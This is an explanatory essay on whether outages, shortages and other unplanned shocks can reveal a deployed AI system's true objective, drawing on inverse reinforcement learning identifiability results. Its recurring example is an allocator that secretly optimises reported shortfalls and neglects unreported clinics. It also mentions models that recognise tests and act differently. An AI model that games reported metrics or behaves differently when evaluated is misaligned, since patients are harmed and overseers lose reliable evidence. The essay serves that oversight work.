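# Whether natural crises can reveal what deployed AI systems are trying to achieve

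## What would it mean for a crisis to reveal an AI system's objective?

An AI system's objective is the goal or reward whose pursuit best predicts the system's choices, including in conditions nobody has yet observed. Developers know the reward they trained the system on, and operators know the instructions they gave it, but the system may have come to pursue something else. People therefore have to infer its objective from its behaviour, and several objectives may fit its past behaviour equally well. Stated objectives that fit equally well are called rival objectives, and observational equivalence means that rival objectives predict the same observed behaviour.

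Collecting more behaviour of the same sort does not help us choose between rival explanations that fit it equally well. Identification means that the available data, however plentiful, are compatible with only one of the rival explanations. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a paper on how outsiders might audit digital platforms, gives a strict definition, under which a quantity is identifiable if the probability distribution of the observational data determines it uniquely. Because this definition takes the whole distribution as known, more records from the same conditions cannot fix a failure of identification.

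A change in conditions might reveal an AI system's objective. A shock is an abrupt change in a system's conditions, and it is exogenous if the system neither caused nor influenced it. A natural experiment is a study that uses variation the researcher neither designed nor controlled. A crisis would reveal the system's objective if it worked as a natural experiment in which the new conditions made two rival objectives lead to different actions, and the system's next choices fit only one of them.

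### An allocator with two possible objectives

Suppose that an AI divides a medicine among 10 clinics, each of which needs 100 doses a week. Call the shortfall at a clinic the number of doses by which its delivery falls below 100. Under objective N (for need), the system minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls at all the clinics:

N: minimise s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀²

Under objective S (for statistics), it minimises the same sum, but a shortfall counts only if it appears in the weekly report:

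S: minimise r₁s₁² + r₂s₂² + … + r₁₀s₁₀², where r is 1 for a clinic whose shortfall appears in the report and 0 for any other

Squaring penalizes a shortage more when it is concentrated in fewer clinics. One clinic short by 20 doses adds 400, while two clinics that are each short by 10 add a total of 200. With 1,000 doses and full reporting, sending 100 doses to every clinic is the single best answer under both objectives, because any other division leaves at least one clinic short.

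S could arise by accident, because developers who scored the system on the weekly reports would reward N and S identically throughout training. The system's mistakes would not distinguish the two objectives either. If it sent 90 doses to one clinic and 110 to another, both objectives would assign a penalty of 100, because the two formulas are identical when every r equals 1. Ten years of fully reported deliveries would therefore be no more informative than the first week, and only an event that affects reporting can separate N from S. The difference matters because S gives no weight to a clinic whose shortfall goes unreported.

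### Whether there is one objective to find

The allocator is simple by design, but researchers disagree about whether a system built on a large language model has a single objective. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that preferences sampled independently from such models are highly coherent, increasingly so with scale, and that value systems have in a meaningful sense emerged in the models. Other researchers think a model is a superposition of many possible characters with no stable identity beneath them.

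Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim of coherence more strictly. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of 100 statements from the earlier work, turning each statement into a series of seven steps. A model that chooses a statement over a fixed alternative should choose a stronger version of it at least as often. They compared each series with 30 alternatives. Averaged over 16 model configurations, the rate of choosing the statement from the series rose without a reversal in only 59.5% of these comparisons. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1%. The choices were still far from random. A regression on the step number and the identity of the alternative ranked held-out choices correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 66% with the step labels shuffled.

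*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the many-characters view. The researchers trained a probe, a simple readout of a model's internal activity, to predict which tasks the default assistant character prefers. The same probe weakly predicted the preferences of an "evil" character (a correlation of 0.24), even though those preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's (a correlation of −0.15). So the characters share some internal representation of what they favour, but the researchers found no clear preference that held whichever character the model adopted.

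If that is right, the objective belongs to the deployed system, which is the model together with its instructions, its tools and the persona they evoke. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defines a persona as a stable, reidentifiable profile with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. That is about as much stability as the inquiry needs. But a crisis changes what the model reads, which may change the persona. Odd behaviour during a crisis could then reflect an objective that the crisis produced, in which case it would be weak evidence of the objective the system had before.

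A failure may also serve no goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually asked a model each question at least 30 times and split its errors into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way every time, and variance, the scatter between attempts. On every task they measured, variance made up a larger share of the errors as models reasoned or acted for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. The distinction between bias and variance applies to deployed agents in late 2026, though the figures do not, because the experiments used 2025 models and needed tasks with a known target. If the allocator produced a different division each time its operators reran the same week, one strange division in an emergency would be poor evidence for S.

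If we define an objective by how well it predicts behaviour, we can proceed without settling any of this. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes as holding that anything whose behaviour is well predicted by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes the general doctrine, interpretationism, which holds roughly that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Some philosophers consider more than behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Dennett's test is enough here, and we can use it without accepting his conclusion about belief. Saying that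 the allocator has objective S means that S predicts its deliveries better than N does.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes this test quantitative. Its method starts with a candidate utility function and constructs, for each level of success an agent could achieve, the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. It then selects the policy that best predicts the system's behaviour and measures how much better that policy predicts it than a uniform guess does. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best cheese-seeking policy predicts these moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would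 score 0.69.

The measure gives the degree to which a system pursues a given objective. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses which objective it pursues, by inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent pursues it. Neither helps with the allocator under full reporting, because N and S get the same score whatever the allocator does.

Some utility function can always be fitted to a fixed set of choices, so a good fit alone doesn't show that a system has an objective. Ajayi and colleagues raise this objection to earlier claims of coherence. An objective must also predict choices in conditions not yet seen, which is a demanding requirement. Ajayi and colleagues drew their own held-out choices at random from the same ladders and alternatives as the rest, so success on them shows that a model's preferences extend to neighbouring cases. It doesn't show how the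 model would choose when its circumstances change in kind, which a crisis might help reveal.

### A system's effect and a system's aim

A system's effect, which is easily confused with its objective, is the difference between what happens and what would have happened if the system had been absent or had acted otherwise. If the allocator breaks down for a week and the staff divide the doses by hand, with some mistakes, an observer can learn what the allocator contributes by comparing that week with an ordinary one. This comparison doesn't distinguish N from S, because under either the allocator would have sent 100 doses to each clinic.

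Several studies have used failures of AI services in this way. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to find out whether investors rely on it. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, the team found eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. The outages fell on different days and at different times, so regular market patterns were unlikely to explain any change in trading. The team also searched the news for other services that had failed at the same time.

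Trading volume dropped by roughly 10% of the average level in Chong's account and roughly 6% in Lee's, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, both published by the researchers' university. The drop was larger for firms with corporate news immediately before or during an outage, and for firms in which transient institutional investors held more of the shares. It did not appear until about half an hour after an outage began, so the researchers infer that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and probably not to execute trades.

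The drop in trading volume during ChatGPT outages is fairly good evidence about investors, but it is not evidence about ChatGPT's objective, because ChatGPT makes no choices while it is offline. Trading volume would drop by the same amount whether the chatbot aimed to give accurate analysis or to keep its users engaged, provided that investors had found it equally useful in both cases. An outage can be evidence about a system's objective only if something around the system fails while the system itself keeps making choices.

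Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, comes closer to that arrangement. Wu compiled a registry of AI outages, including 709 disruptions of between one hour and 24 hours at 17 model vendors, and compared it with public blockchain records of automated trading. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses that released new trading programs fell to about two thirds of its usual level. Programs already in operation carried on, and arbitrage (trades that exploit price differences between markets) stood at 0.99 of its normal rate during outage hours. These programs kept making choices through a shock, but the shock hit the programmers' tools and left the programs' own conditions much as they were. Wu also counted the trades without examining what they aimed at, and built an assumption about that aim into the counting rule, which classifies a chain of swaps as arbitrage only if the last swap returns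 at least the initial stake.

The theory of platform audits similarly presupposes an objective. In the main example of Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, an auditor wants to know how a video platform's recommendations change what people watch. A jump in the price of Bitcoin, for example, sends viewers to cryptocurrency videos for reasons unrelated to past recommendations, and the platform responds. The auditor can use such disturbances to isolate the influence of the recommendations. Disturbances at two points in time are sufficient if the platform is responsive enough, but a disturbance at only one point generally isn't. The auditor learns how the recommendations affect viewers, having assumed from the start that the platform seeks to maximise profit.

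### Four kinds of event

Four kinds of unplanned event might reveal an AI system's objective. In an outage, a service that the system or its users depend on stops working. In a market crash, prices fall faster and further than in the data that trading and pricing algorithms learned from. A rule change alters what a system, or the people around it, are allowed to do. A capability release suddenly puts a stronger model or a new tool into use, allowing actions that weren't possible the day before.

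On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, a rule change that was also, in effect, an outage for Italian users. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the ban as a natural experiment to estimate that Italian firms with high exposure to the technology had a market reaction about 9% worse than firms with low exposure. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italian programmers became less likely to release software on GitHub during the first two business days of the ban, but soon recovered. Both findings concern what people lose without a chatbot.

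The main reason to study unplanned events is that planned experiments are often not an option. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that experiments on live platforms can be ethically fraught, technically difficult or prohibitively expensive, and outside investigators may have no power to run them. Nobody would withhold medicine from a clinic to see whether the allocator responds. A simulation avoids harming clinics, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave accordingly. A planned test also covers only the conditions its designer thinks to include. A designer who never considered that reports might fail could run the allocator through thousands of simulated weeks, including shortages, and come no closer to telling N from S.

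A planned test, by contrast, can have a known answer. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 24 persona prompts, each of which gives a model intended priorities among its own payoff, the payoffs of others, inequality and the environment. Researchers can then compare the preferences they infer from the model's choices with the priorities they prompted. Investigators have no known answer of this kind for a deployed system in an emergency. If they conclude from the allocator's conduct in a crisis that it pursues S, they have to show by argument that it would have acted differently under N.

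## Which changes in the environment can tell two objectives apart?

Suppose an outbreak raises need from 100 to 110 doses at each of the 10 clinics, while the supply stays at 1,000. The best division under N (which adds up the squares of all the shortfalls) spreads the shortage evenly and sends 100 doses to each clinic. The best division under S (which counts only the shortfalls in the weekly report) is the same, because every clinic is still reporting. If need instead stays at 100 doses per clinic and a factory fire cuts the supply to 700, every clinic gets 70 under both objectives. Either event would be an emergency for the patients, but neither would help anyone tell N from S.

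Now suppose the fire coincides with a network failure that stops four clinics from reporting. Under N, the allocator still sends 70 doses to every clinic. Under S, it sends 100 to each of the six clinics that can report, because shortfalls at the other four don't affect its score. It can send the remaining 100 doses anywhere without changing its score. If it divides them equally among the four clinics that can't report, each gets 25.

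| Supply | Need per clinic | Clinics reporting | Best division under N | Best division under S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 10 | 100 to each | 100 to each |
| 700 | 100 | 10 | 70 to each | 70 to each |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 100 to each | 100 to each reporting clinic, the rest anywhere |
| 700 | 100 | 6 | 70 to each | 100 to each reporting clinic, the rest anywhere |

The kind of shock therefore matters as well as its size. If every clinic reports, no fall in supply, however deep, can separate N from S. If four clinics are silent, a loss of only 10 doses is enough in principle to separate them. Under N, each clinic would get 99 doses. Under S, the reporting clinics would get 100 each and the silent ones at most 97.5 on average, although an observer could easily mistake so small a gap for an ordinary error.

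A reporting failure without a shortage gives a one-sided test. S doesn't constrain how the allocator divides the 400 doses that the reporting clinics don't need. If it sends 50 to one silent clinic and 150 to another, it isn't pursuing N. If it sends 100 to each, the observer learns nothing, because that division is also among the best under S.

In ordinary weeks a shortfall always leads to an entry in the report, but the network failure breaks that link. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked out which changes of this kind are enough to determine the reward of a simplified system.

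### Why one environment never fixes the reward

Their usual model is the Markov decision process, in which a system moves among states by taking actions. From here on, s is a state and r a reward, rather than the shortfall and reporting flag they stood for earlier. The transition dynamics T(s′|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that arrives one step later worth γ times as much. The system acts to maximise its expected total discounted reward.

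Many of the theorems also assume a bonus for varied behaviour, with weight λ. The bonus leads the system to take every action some of the time and better actions more often, so the frequencies measure how much better one action is than another. Without it an observer learns little more than which action is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, rearranged the equations for such a system's best behaviour into a formula for its reward:

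r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here π(a|s) is the frequency with which the system takes action a in state s, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and v(s) is the discounted total, bonus included, that the system can expect from state s onwards. Someone who watches for long enough can estimate π and T as closely as they like, but they can't observe v, and Cao and colleagues proved that they can't deduce it either. For any choice of v, exactly one reward produces the observed behaviour together with those values, so a system with 50 states leaves 50 numbers undetermined. This is because a system may take an action for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to, and an observer who sees only one environment can always explain the same behaviour with more of one motive and less of the other.

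Suppose a system is always in one of two states, A and B, and has two actions, "stay" and "switch". Its discount factor is 0.9. We watch it for a long time, and it chooses each action half the time in both states. The obvious explanation is that its reward is zero everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer either action.

But we can choose any v, so suppose we raise it by 1 in state A and leave it unchanged in B. The formula then gives another reward, which we can call the exit reward. In A, it is 1 for "switch" and 0.1 for "stay". In B, it is −0.9 for "switch" and 0 for "stay". The differences between actions cancel out over time. A system that starts in A and stays forever gets 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which adds up to 1. One that switches at every step gets 1 − 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.6561 + 0.6561 − …, which also adds up to 1. Every path from A has a total of 1 and every path from B has a total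 of 0, so the system again has no reason to prefer either action.

Adding a term of the form v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) to a reward is known as potential shaping. The theorem of Cao and colleagues covers systems with finitely many states and actions. For tasks of fixed length, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones, which may describe modern AI systems better. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with fixed dynamics, behaviour identifies a reward only up to potential shaping and up to changes in situations that the system has no chance of meeting. The second exception matters for crises because behaviour in normal operation doesn't constrain the reward in situations that never arise there.

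### What a second environment adds

The ambiguity shrinks if the same system also acts under different dynamics with the same reward. The formula then applies twice, with one v for each environment, and both versions must give the same reward. Cao and colleagues showed that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Behaviour alone can't determine that constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes what the system does.

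To see what "sufficiently" means, suppose that two rewards fit the behaviour before and during a crisis. Let u(s) be the difference between the values they give to state s in normal conditions, and w(s) the difference during the crisis. The gap between the two rewards is then u(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) u(s′). It also equals the same expression with w in place of u and the crisis dynamics in place of the normal ones. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state-action pair. If u and w are constant across states in every solution, the two rewards differ only by a constant, and behavioural data cannot narrow the reward any further.

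Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that is easy to check. They put the coefficients of the equations in a matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent equations. With n states there are 2n unknowns, and two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

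In the two-state case, imagine a crisis in which "switch" fails half the time and leaves the system where it was. There are four equations:

- "stay" in A: 0.1u(A) = 0.1w(A)
- "stay" in B: 0.1u(B) = 0.1w(B)
- "switch" in A: u(A) − 0.9u(B) = 0.55w(A) − 0.45w(B)
- "switch" in B: u(B) − 0.9u(A) = 0.55w(B) − 0.45w(A)

The equations for "stay" make u and w equal. Each equation for "switch" then reduces to u(A) = u(B), so one of them is redundant and the rank is 3. This equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the crisis identifies the reward up to a constant.

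During the crisis, a failed "switch" in A still earns 1 under the exit reward, and the system remains in A, where it can earn this again. With λ = 0.1, a system with the exit reward would therefore shift to choosing "switch" about 69% of the time in A and about 31% in B. A system with zero reward would still choose it half the time in both.

This depends on rewarding the choice of "switch" itself. If the exit reward gave 1 only when the system actually left A, and likewise gave its other rewards only for actual moves, every path from A would still be worth 1 during the crisis. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that this kind of shaping, which depends on the state actually reached, leaves the best policies unchanged whatever the dynamics, so no change in the dynamics could expose the difference. This matters less than it might seem, because two rewards that predict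 the same choices under all dynamics amount to the same objective.

The theorems are about several "experts", each behaving optimally in its own environment. Rolland and colleagues point out that they also apply to a single system in a changing environment, if its reward stays fixed and it adapts to the changes. Both conditions matter in a crisis, which may arrive faster than a system can adapt. Suppose a system with the exit reward doesn't notice that "switch" has begun to fail, and keeps choosing each action half the time. An investigator who assumes it has adapted will wrongly conclude that its reward is zero.

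A change in the discount factor can also tell two objectives apart, just as a change in the dynamics can. In the two-state example, watching the system at γ = 0.9 and again at γ = 0.5 would identify the reward even if "switch" never failed. A discount factor can represent the chance that a task will continue, so an event that makes the task more likely to end early might also help identify the reward, if the system takes the event into account.

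The rank condition is easy to meet if environments differ at random. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics for 18 states and 5 actions, and in all 100 trials the rank was 35, the number required. They also tried a grid of 100 squares on which moves go astray with some probability. Changing that probability from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to recover the reward. A fairly simple disturbance can therefore be enough where the system's actions govern what happens next, although the calculation becomes sensitive to estimation errors when the two environments are nearly alike.

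It fails where actions have no effect on the state. If the state moves between A and B regardless of which action the system takes, the equation for "switch" duplicates the equation for "stay" in each state, so the rank is at most 2. This remains true even if a crisis completely changes how the state moves, as long as actions still don't influence it. Behaviour then shows which action the system prefers in each state, but not whether it would rather be in A or B.

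### Crises that the system cannot influence

Most deployed systems fall between these extremes, influencing some parts of their surroundings and not others. Rolland and colleagues call a part of the state exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the system's actions or the rest of the state. Researchers have modelled weather, customer demand and stock market fluctuations this way. An exogenous variable can still affect everything else, as rain affects traffic, and its behaviour can differ from one environment to the next.

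If the state contains even one such variable, the reward is not identifiable, even up to a constant, from any number of environments. The proof in the paper finds an additional solution to the equations, but a more direct argument is available. Write e for the exogenous variable and add to the reward any function h(e). The system's discounted total rises by

h(e₀) + γh(e₁) + γ²h(e₂) + …

where e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are the values of the variable at successive steps. The system's actions don't affect any of these values, so the expected increase is the same for every policy. The policy that was best before is still the best. A crisis may change the probabilities of the various values of e, and the expected increase will change with them, but it will again be the same for every policy.

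A system that values crises but cannot cause them therefore behaves exactly like one that does not value them. For example, the allocator could have an objective that penalises shortfalls as N does but also adds a reward of 1,000 for every week in which the national supply runs low. If it has no influence over the supply, it will send 100 doses to each clinic in a normal week and 70 in a shortage, as it would under N. The extra term would stay hidden however many shortages occurred. It would begin to affect the allocator's behaviour if the allocator gained some influence over the supply, for instance by placing the orders.

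A crisis that an AI system cannot influence is useful as a natural experiment because investigators can attribute changes in the system's behaviour to the change in conditions. But because the system could neither cause nor prevent the crisis, its behaviour can show how it acts in an emergency but not whether it would welcome one.

The theorem treats a variable as exogenous only if the system has no influence on it. A large trading system moves prices a little whenever it trades, so prices are not exogenous to it, and a preference for crashes could in principle affect how it behaves. This effect would be smaller if the system had less influence on prices.

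### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reward

An operator planning for the next emergency may not need to know the system's whole reward, only what the system will do in that emergency. Past behaviour alone is a poor guide to this. Cao and colleagues trace the reason to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their conditions change, so a government considering a new policy can't rely on a model that only describes their old decisions. A set of candidate rewards is a better guide if they all lead to the same behaviour in the new conditions.

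Rolland and colleagues worked out when every reward that fits a system's behaviour in two environments also correctly predicts its behaviour in a third. This happens exactly when watching the system in the third environment could not rule out any of those rewards. Otherwise, at least one of them gives a wrong prediction there. They express this condition as another comparison of ranks, which requires knowing the dynamics of all three environments but not the system's behaviour in the third.

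Rolland and colleagues tested the idea in a Windy Gridworld. An agent moves about a grid of 100 squares, and at each step a wind pushes it one square further in a direction it cannot influence. The state consists of the agent's position and the wind's direction, which gives 400 states. As the theorem requires, the reward remained unidentifiable however many experts they observed. Observing experts who faced different mixtures of winds narrowed the possible rewards, but experts beyond the fourth added nothing. A reward recovered from four experts differed from the true one but still produced the right behaviour under a mixture of winds that none of them had faced. They conjecture that the number of experts needed is linked to the number of possible wind directions.

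Their other test used a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm controls its capital but not its productivity, which fluctuates randomly. The model again has 400 states, so identification would need a rank of 799. Two environments, in which these fluctuations had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of 552, so the reward was far from identified. Even so, the condition for prediction held in a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the recovered reward correctly predicted the firm's investment there.

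These results are encouraging, but the new environments differed from the old ones only in how often or how violently a familiar variable changed. Similarly, an observer who has seen the allocator cope with one fully reported shortage can predict what it will do in a worse one, because N and S lead to the same actions whenever a shortage is fully reported. The observer cannot be as confident about a week in which the reports fail, which is when patients most need the prediction to be right.

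### Restricting what the reward can depend on

Another remedy is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, so that only the weights have to be found. For the firm, Rolland and colleagues used output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment as the features. With 400 states and d features, recovering the weights exactly requires a rank of 800 + d. The two environments gave a rank of 803, which is what three features require. The recovered weights were exactly right, at 1 for output, 1 for remaining capital and −1 for investment.

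The restriction succeeds here because it removes the ambiguity by assumption. None of the three features depends on productivity alone, so no choice of weights can represent a firm that simply likes productive times. That may be a reasonable assumption about firms, which economists have long modelled as maximising profit. It would be risky for an AI system whose objective is in doubt, so the choice of features deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of crisis. If investigators described the allocator's reward by a single feature, the sum of the squared shortfalls, they would rule out S before looking at any data. If they included the reported shortfalls as a separate feature, they could not tell from fully reported weeks how to divide the weight between the two.

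*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains the second problem in general terms. An environment can reveal a reward only through the differences in features that the system can produce there. The paper proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the reward ambiguous in another. In one of its examples, lessons from the more informative environment carry over to the less informative one, but not the other way round. For the allocator, a week in which every clinic reports is the uninformative environment. When some clinics stop reporting, the total of reported shortfalls can differ from the total of all shortfalls, and in a shortage the allocator has to choose which one to reduce.

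### Two named rivals

An investigator can tell whether the allocator pursues N or S without identifying its full reward, because there is only one candidate to exclude. Nobody could recover the full reward in this example, because the supply is exogenous, but a single week with a shortage and four silent clinics is enough to distinguish N from S.

The formula for the reward also gives a test for whether two candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour. Under a given set of dynamics, they do if and only if the difference between them has the form u(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) u(s′) for some function u. By this test, the exit reward and zero reward lead to the same behaviour in normal conditions, but not once "switch" becomes unreliable. The calculation doesn't use observations of the system's behaviour, so investigators who have written down two candidate rewards, and who know roughly how an outage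 or a shortage would change the dynamics, can work out in advance which events would tell them apart.

Ruling out S does not establish N, because another objective may fit the same observations. Under objective E (for equality), the allocator sends every clinic the same number of doses. E gives the same division as N in every row of the table above. An observer who saw 70 doses go to each clinic during the shortage and the network failure could therefore reject S but could not conclude that the allocator responds to need. Separating N from E takes a shock that makes the clinics' needs unequal. If a flood doubled need at one clinic to 200 while the supply stayed at 1,000, the best division under N would be 190 doses for that clinic and 90 for each of the others, leaving every clinic short by 10. Under E, every clinic would still get 100. This flood would not separate N from S, provided that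 all the clinics could report.

So whether an event is revealing depends on which two objectives are being compared, and an investigator who hasn't thought of E will not know that the flood matters.

### When the investigator can choose

Experimenters who can design the environment need few trials to tell objectives apart. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity that they cannot. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change an agent's choices in any environment. They call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. A reward that is zero everywhere also belongs in this class, because it is consistent with any behaviour. The ambiguity that experiments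 can remove, called experimental unidentifiability, arises because the agent has not yet faced a choice that would distinguish the possible rewards.

In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may carry a smaller reward, so that the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. The agent's behavior in the original maze doesn't show which is true. In a maze with new walls, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In a third maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which gives some indication of their relative value.

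If the reward depends only on the state, an experimenter who can set the dynamics at will can recover the whole reward with a simple procedure. The first step is a knockout tournament to find the best state. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent, in each state, either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair is worth more. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the worst state and the best. The experimenter adjusts the odds after each choice, closing in on the gamble that the agent values exactly as much as the state itself.

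The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, each of the two tournaments takes about 7 experiments and the gambles take about 7 more, for a total of about 21.

This is consistent with the result about exogenous variables, because an experimenter with such powers can put any part of the state under the agent's control, leaving nothing exogenous. The experimenter would test whether the allocator's objective favors shortages by letting it choose whether one occurs.

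Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to assume that anyone can shape an agent's environment so freely. They also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. They tried 1,300 ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze. On average, even the best of these misjudged at least one square by more than 5, half the largest reward. They prove that an experimenter who can use several mazes from a limited set will do nearly as well as possible by picking, at each step, the maze guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards.

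Choosing environments carefully can help even when the options are limited. In theory, two sufficiently different environments may be enough to tell two objectives apart, but the experimenter still has to choose which two. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this choice in a situation many experimenters face, where demonstrations are hard to collect and only a fixed set of dynamics is available. It presents what it describes as the first algorithms that make the choice with a guarantee on the number of demonstrations needed. It also cites earlier experiments in which environments that researchers designed step by step produced more transferable rewards than environments chosen at random.

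Someone observing natural crises can't choose how the environment changes. An experimenter with the powers that Amin and Singh imagine would cut the allocator's supply and stop four clinics from reporting in the first week. The observer has to wait for a shortage and a reporting failure to happen together.

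## What do small disturbances leave undetected?

Observers see plenty of small disturbances while they wait for a revealing crisis. Share prices slip by 1%, or a delivery arrives a few doses short, and the system adjusts. These adjustments show how the system's behaviour changes near its usual operating point. They can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same behaviour there, even if those objectives would lead to very different behaviour further away.

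### Two trading objectives

Let x be the return on a trading system's whole portfolio, so that x = −0.01 is a 1% loss. One system maximises the expected value of log(1 + x). Another maximises the expected value of x − x²/2, which consists of the first two terms of the series

log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …

For small returns, the two formulas therefore differ by about x³/3. At a 1% loss the difference is about 0.0000003. At a 40% loss the values are −0.51 and −0.48, a difference of about 0.03, which is about 90,000 times as large.

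Observers can see what each system chooses but not these values. Suppose each system manages $100 million, and an insurer offers to cover a loss that has a 1% chance of happening. The table shows the most each system would pay for that cover.

| Possible loss | Log system | Quadratic system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,049.83 | $10,049.50 |
| 10% | $105,305 | $104,945 |
| 40% | $509,523 | $478,853 |
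| 90% | $2,276,278 | $1,296,594 |

Nobody could detect the gap of a third of a dollar in the top row. But if the possible loss is 40%, an observer can tell the systems apart by an offer at $500,000, which the log system accepts and the quadratic system declines. The system only has to take the possible loss into account when it decides; the loss doesn't have to happen.

Even a large possible loss may not reveal the difference between the two systems. If both can bet at double or nothing with a 70% chance of winning, each stakes exactly 40% of its portfolio. Their formulas value both the loss and the gain differently, but these differences cancel at the best stake.

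Investors have long used the similarity between quadratic and log utility, because the expected value of the quadratic depends only on the mean and variance of returns. Harry Markowitz, who developed the method of choosing portfolios by mean and variance, said in Morningstar Advisor (2010) that a quadratic is very close to log utility between a loss of 30% or 40% and a gain of 40% or 50%. By that standard, even a 40% loss is only just large enough to distinguish the two.

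Markowitz's *Topics in Applied Investment Management* (2012) describes tests that he and Levy ran on historical returns. Across the annual returns of 149 investment-company portfolios, expected log utility had a correlation of 0.997 with an approximation based on mean and variance. For 97 individual stocks, whose returns vary more, the correlation was 0.880 with annual returns and 0.995 with monthly ones. He later compared six such approximations on records with extreme moves, including those of the German and Japanese stock markets in the twentieth century. The three that did well did not include x − x²/2.

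*Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* used historical returns to compare portfolios that maximise log utility with portfolios chosen by mean and variance, and in many cases found them virtually identical. The formulas for the two objectives first differ at the cubic term, and Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, found that including a third-order term left the mix of assets essentially the same. An investigator with decades of ordinary trading records might therefore be unable to tell which of the two objectives a system had.

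Smaller disturbances can reveal other objectives. Levy and Markowitz also tested one so averse to risk that an investor with it would prefer a certain gain of 10% to an even chance of gaining nothing or a billion percent. Over the same 149 portfolios, its correlation with a mean-variance approximation was only 0.447. The size of disturbance needed to tell two objectives apart depends on how soon they lead to different choices.

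### Aims with a threshold

The log and quadratic objectives drift apart gradually. Other objectives agree completely up to some point and then separate at once. Let s again be the shortfall at a clinic, and suppose that the medicine allocator's penalty for any one clinic stops growing at a shortfall of 50 doses. Developers might cap a penalty in this way to prevent a single disaster from dominating training. Call this objective C (for capped):

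C: minimise min(s₁², 2,500) + min(s₂², 2,500) + … + min(s₁₀², 2,500)

If the supply falls from 1,000 doses to 830, the best plan under both N and C is to give each clinic 83 doses. If it falls to 820, equal division is still best under N, but the best plan under C is to send one clinic nothing and the other nine about 91 doses each. That plan has a total penalty of about 3,211 under C, compared with 3,240 for equal division. The best plan under C changes at a shortage of about 178 doses, when equal division would leave each clinic only about 18 doses short, far below the cap.

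In principle, a precise enough record of small losses could distinguish the log system from the quadratic one. But when an allocator always chooses the best division, its behavior in a smaller shortage gives no such clue about C. An observer could watch it handle a hundred shortages of 170 doses and have no reason to expect it to abandon a clinic in a shortage of 180.

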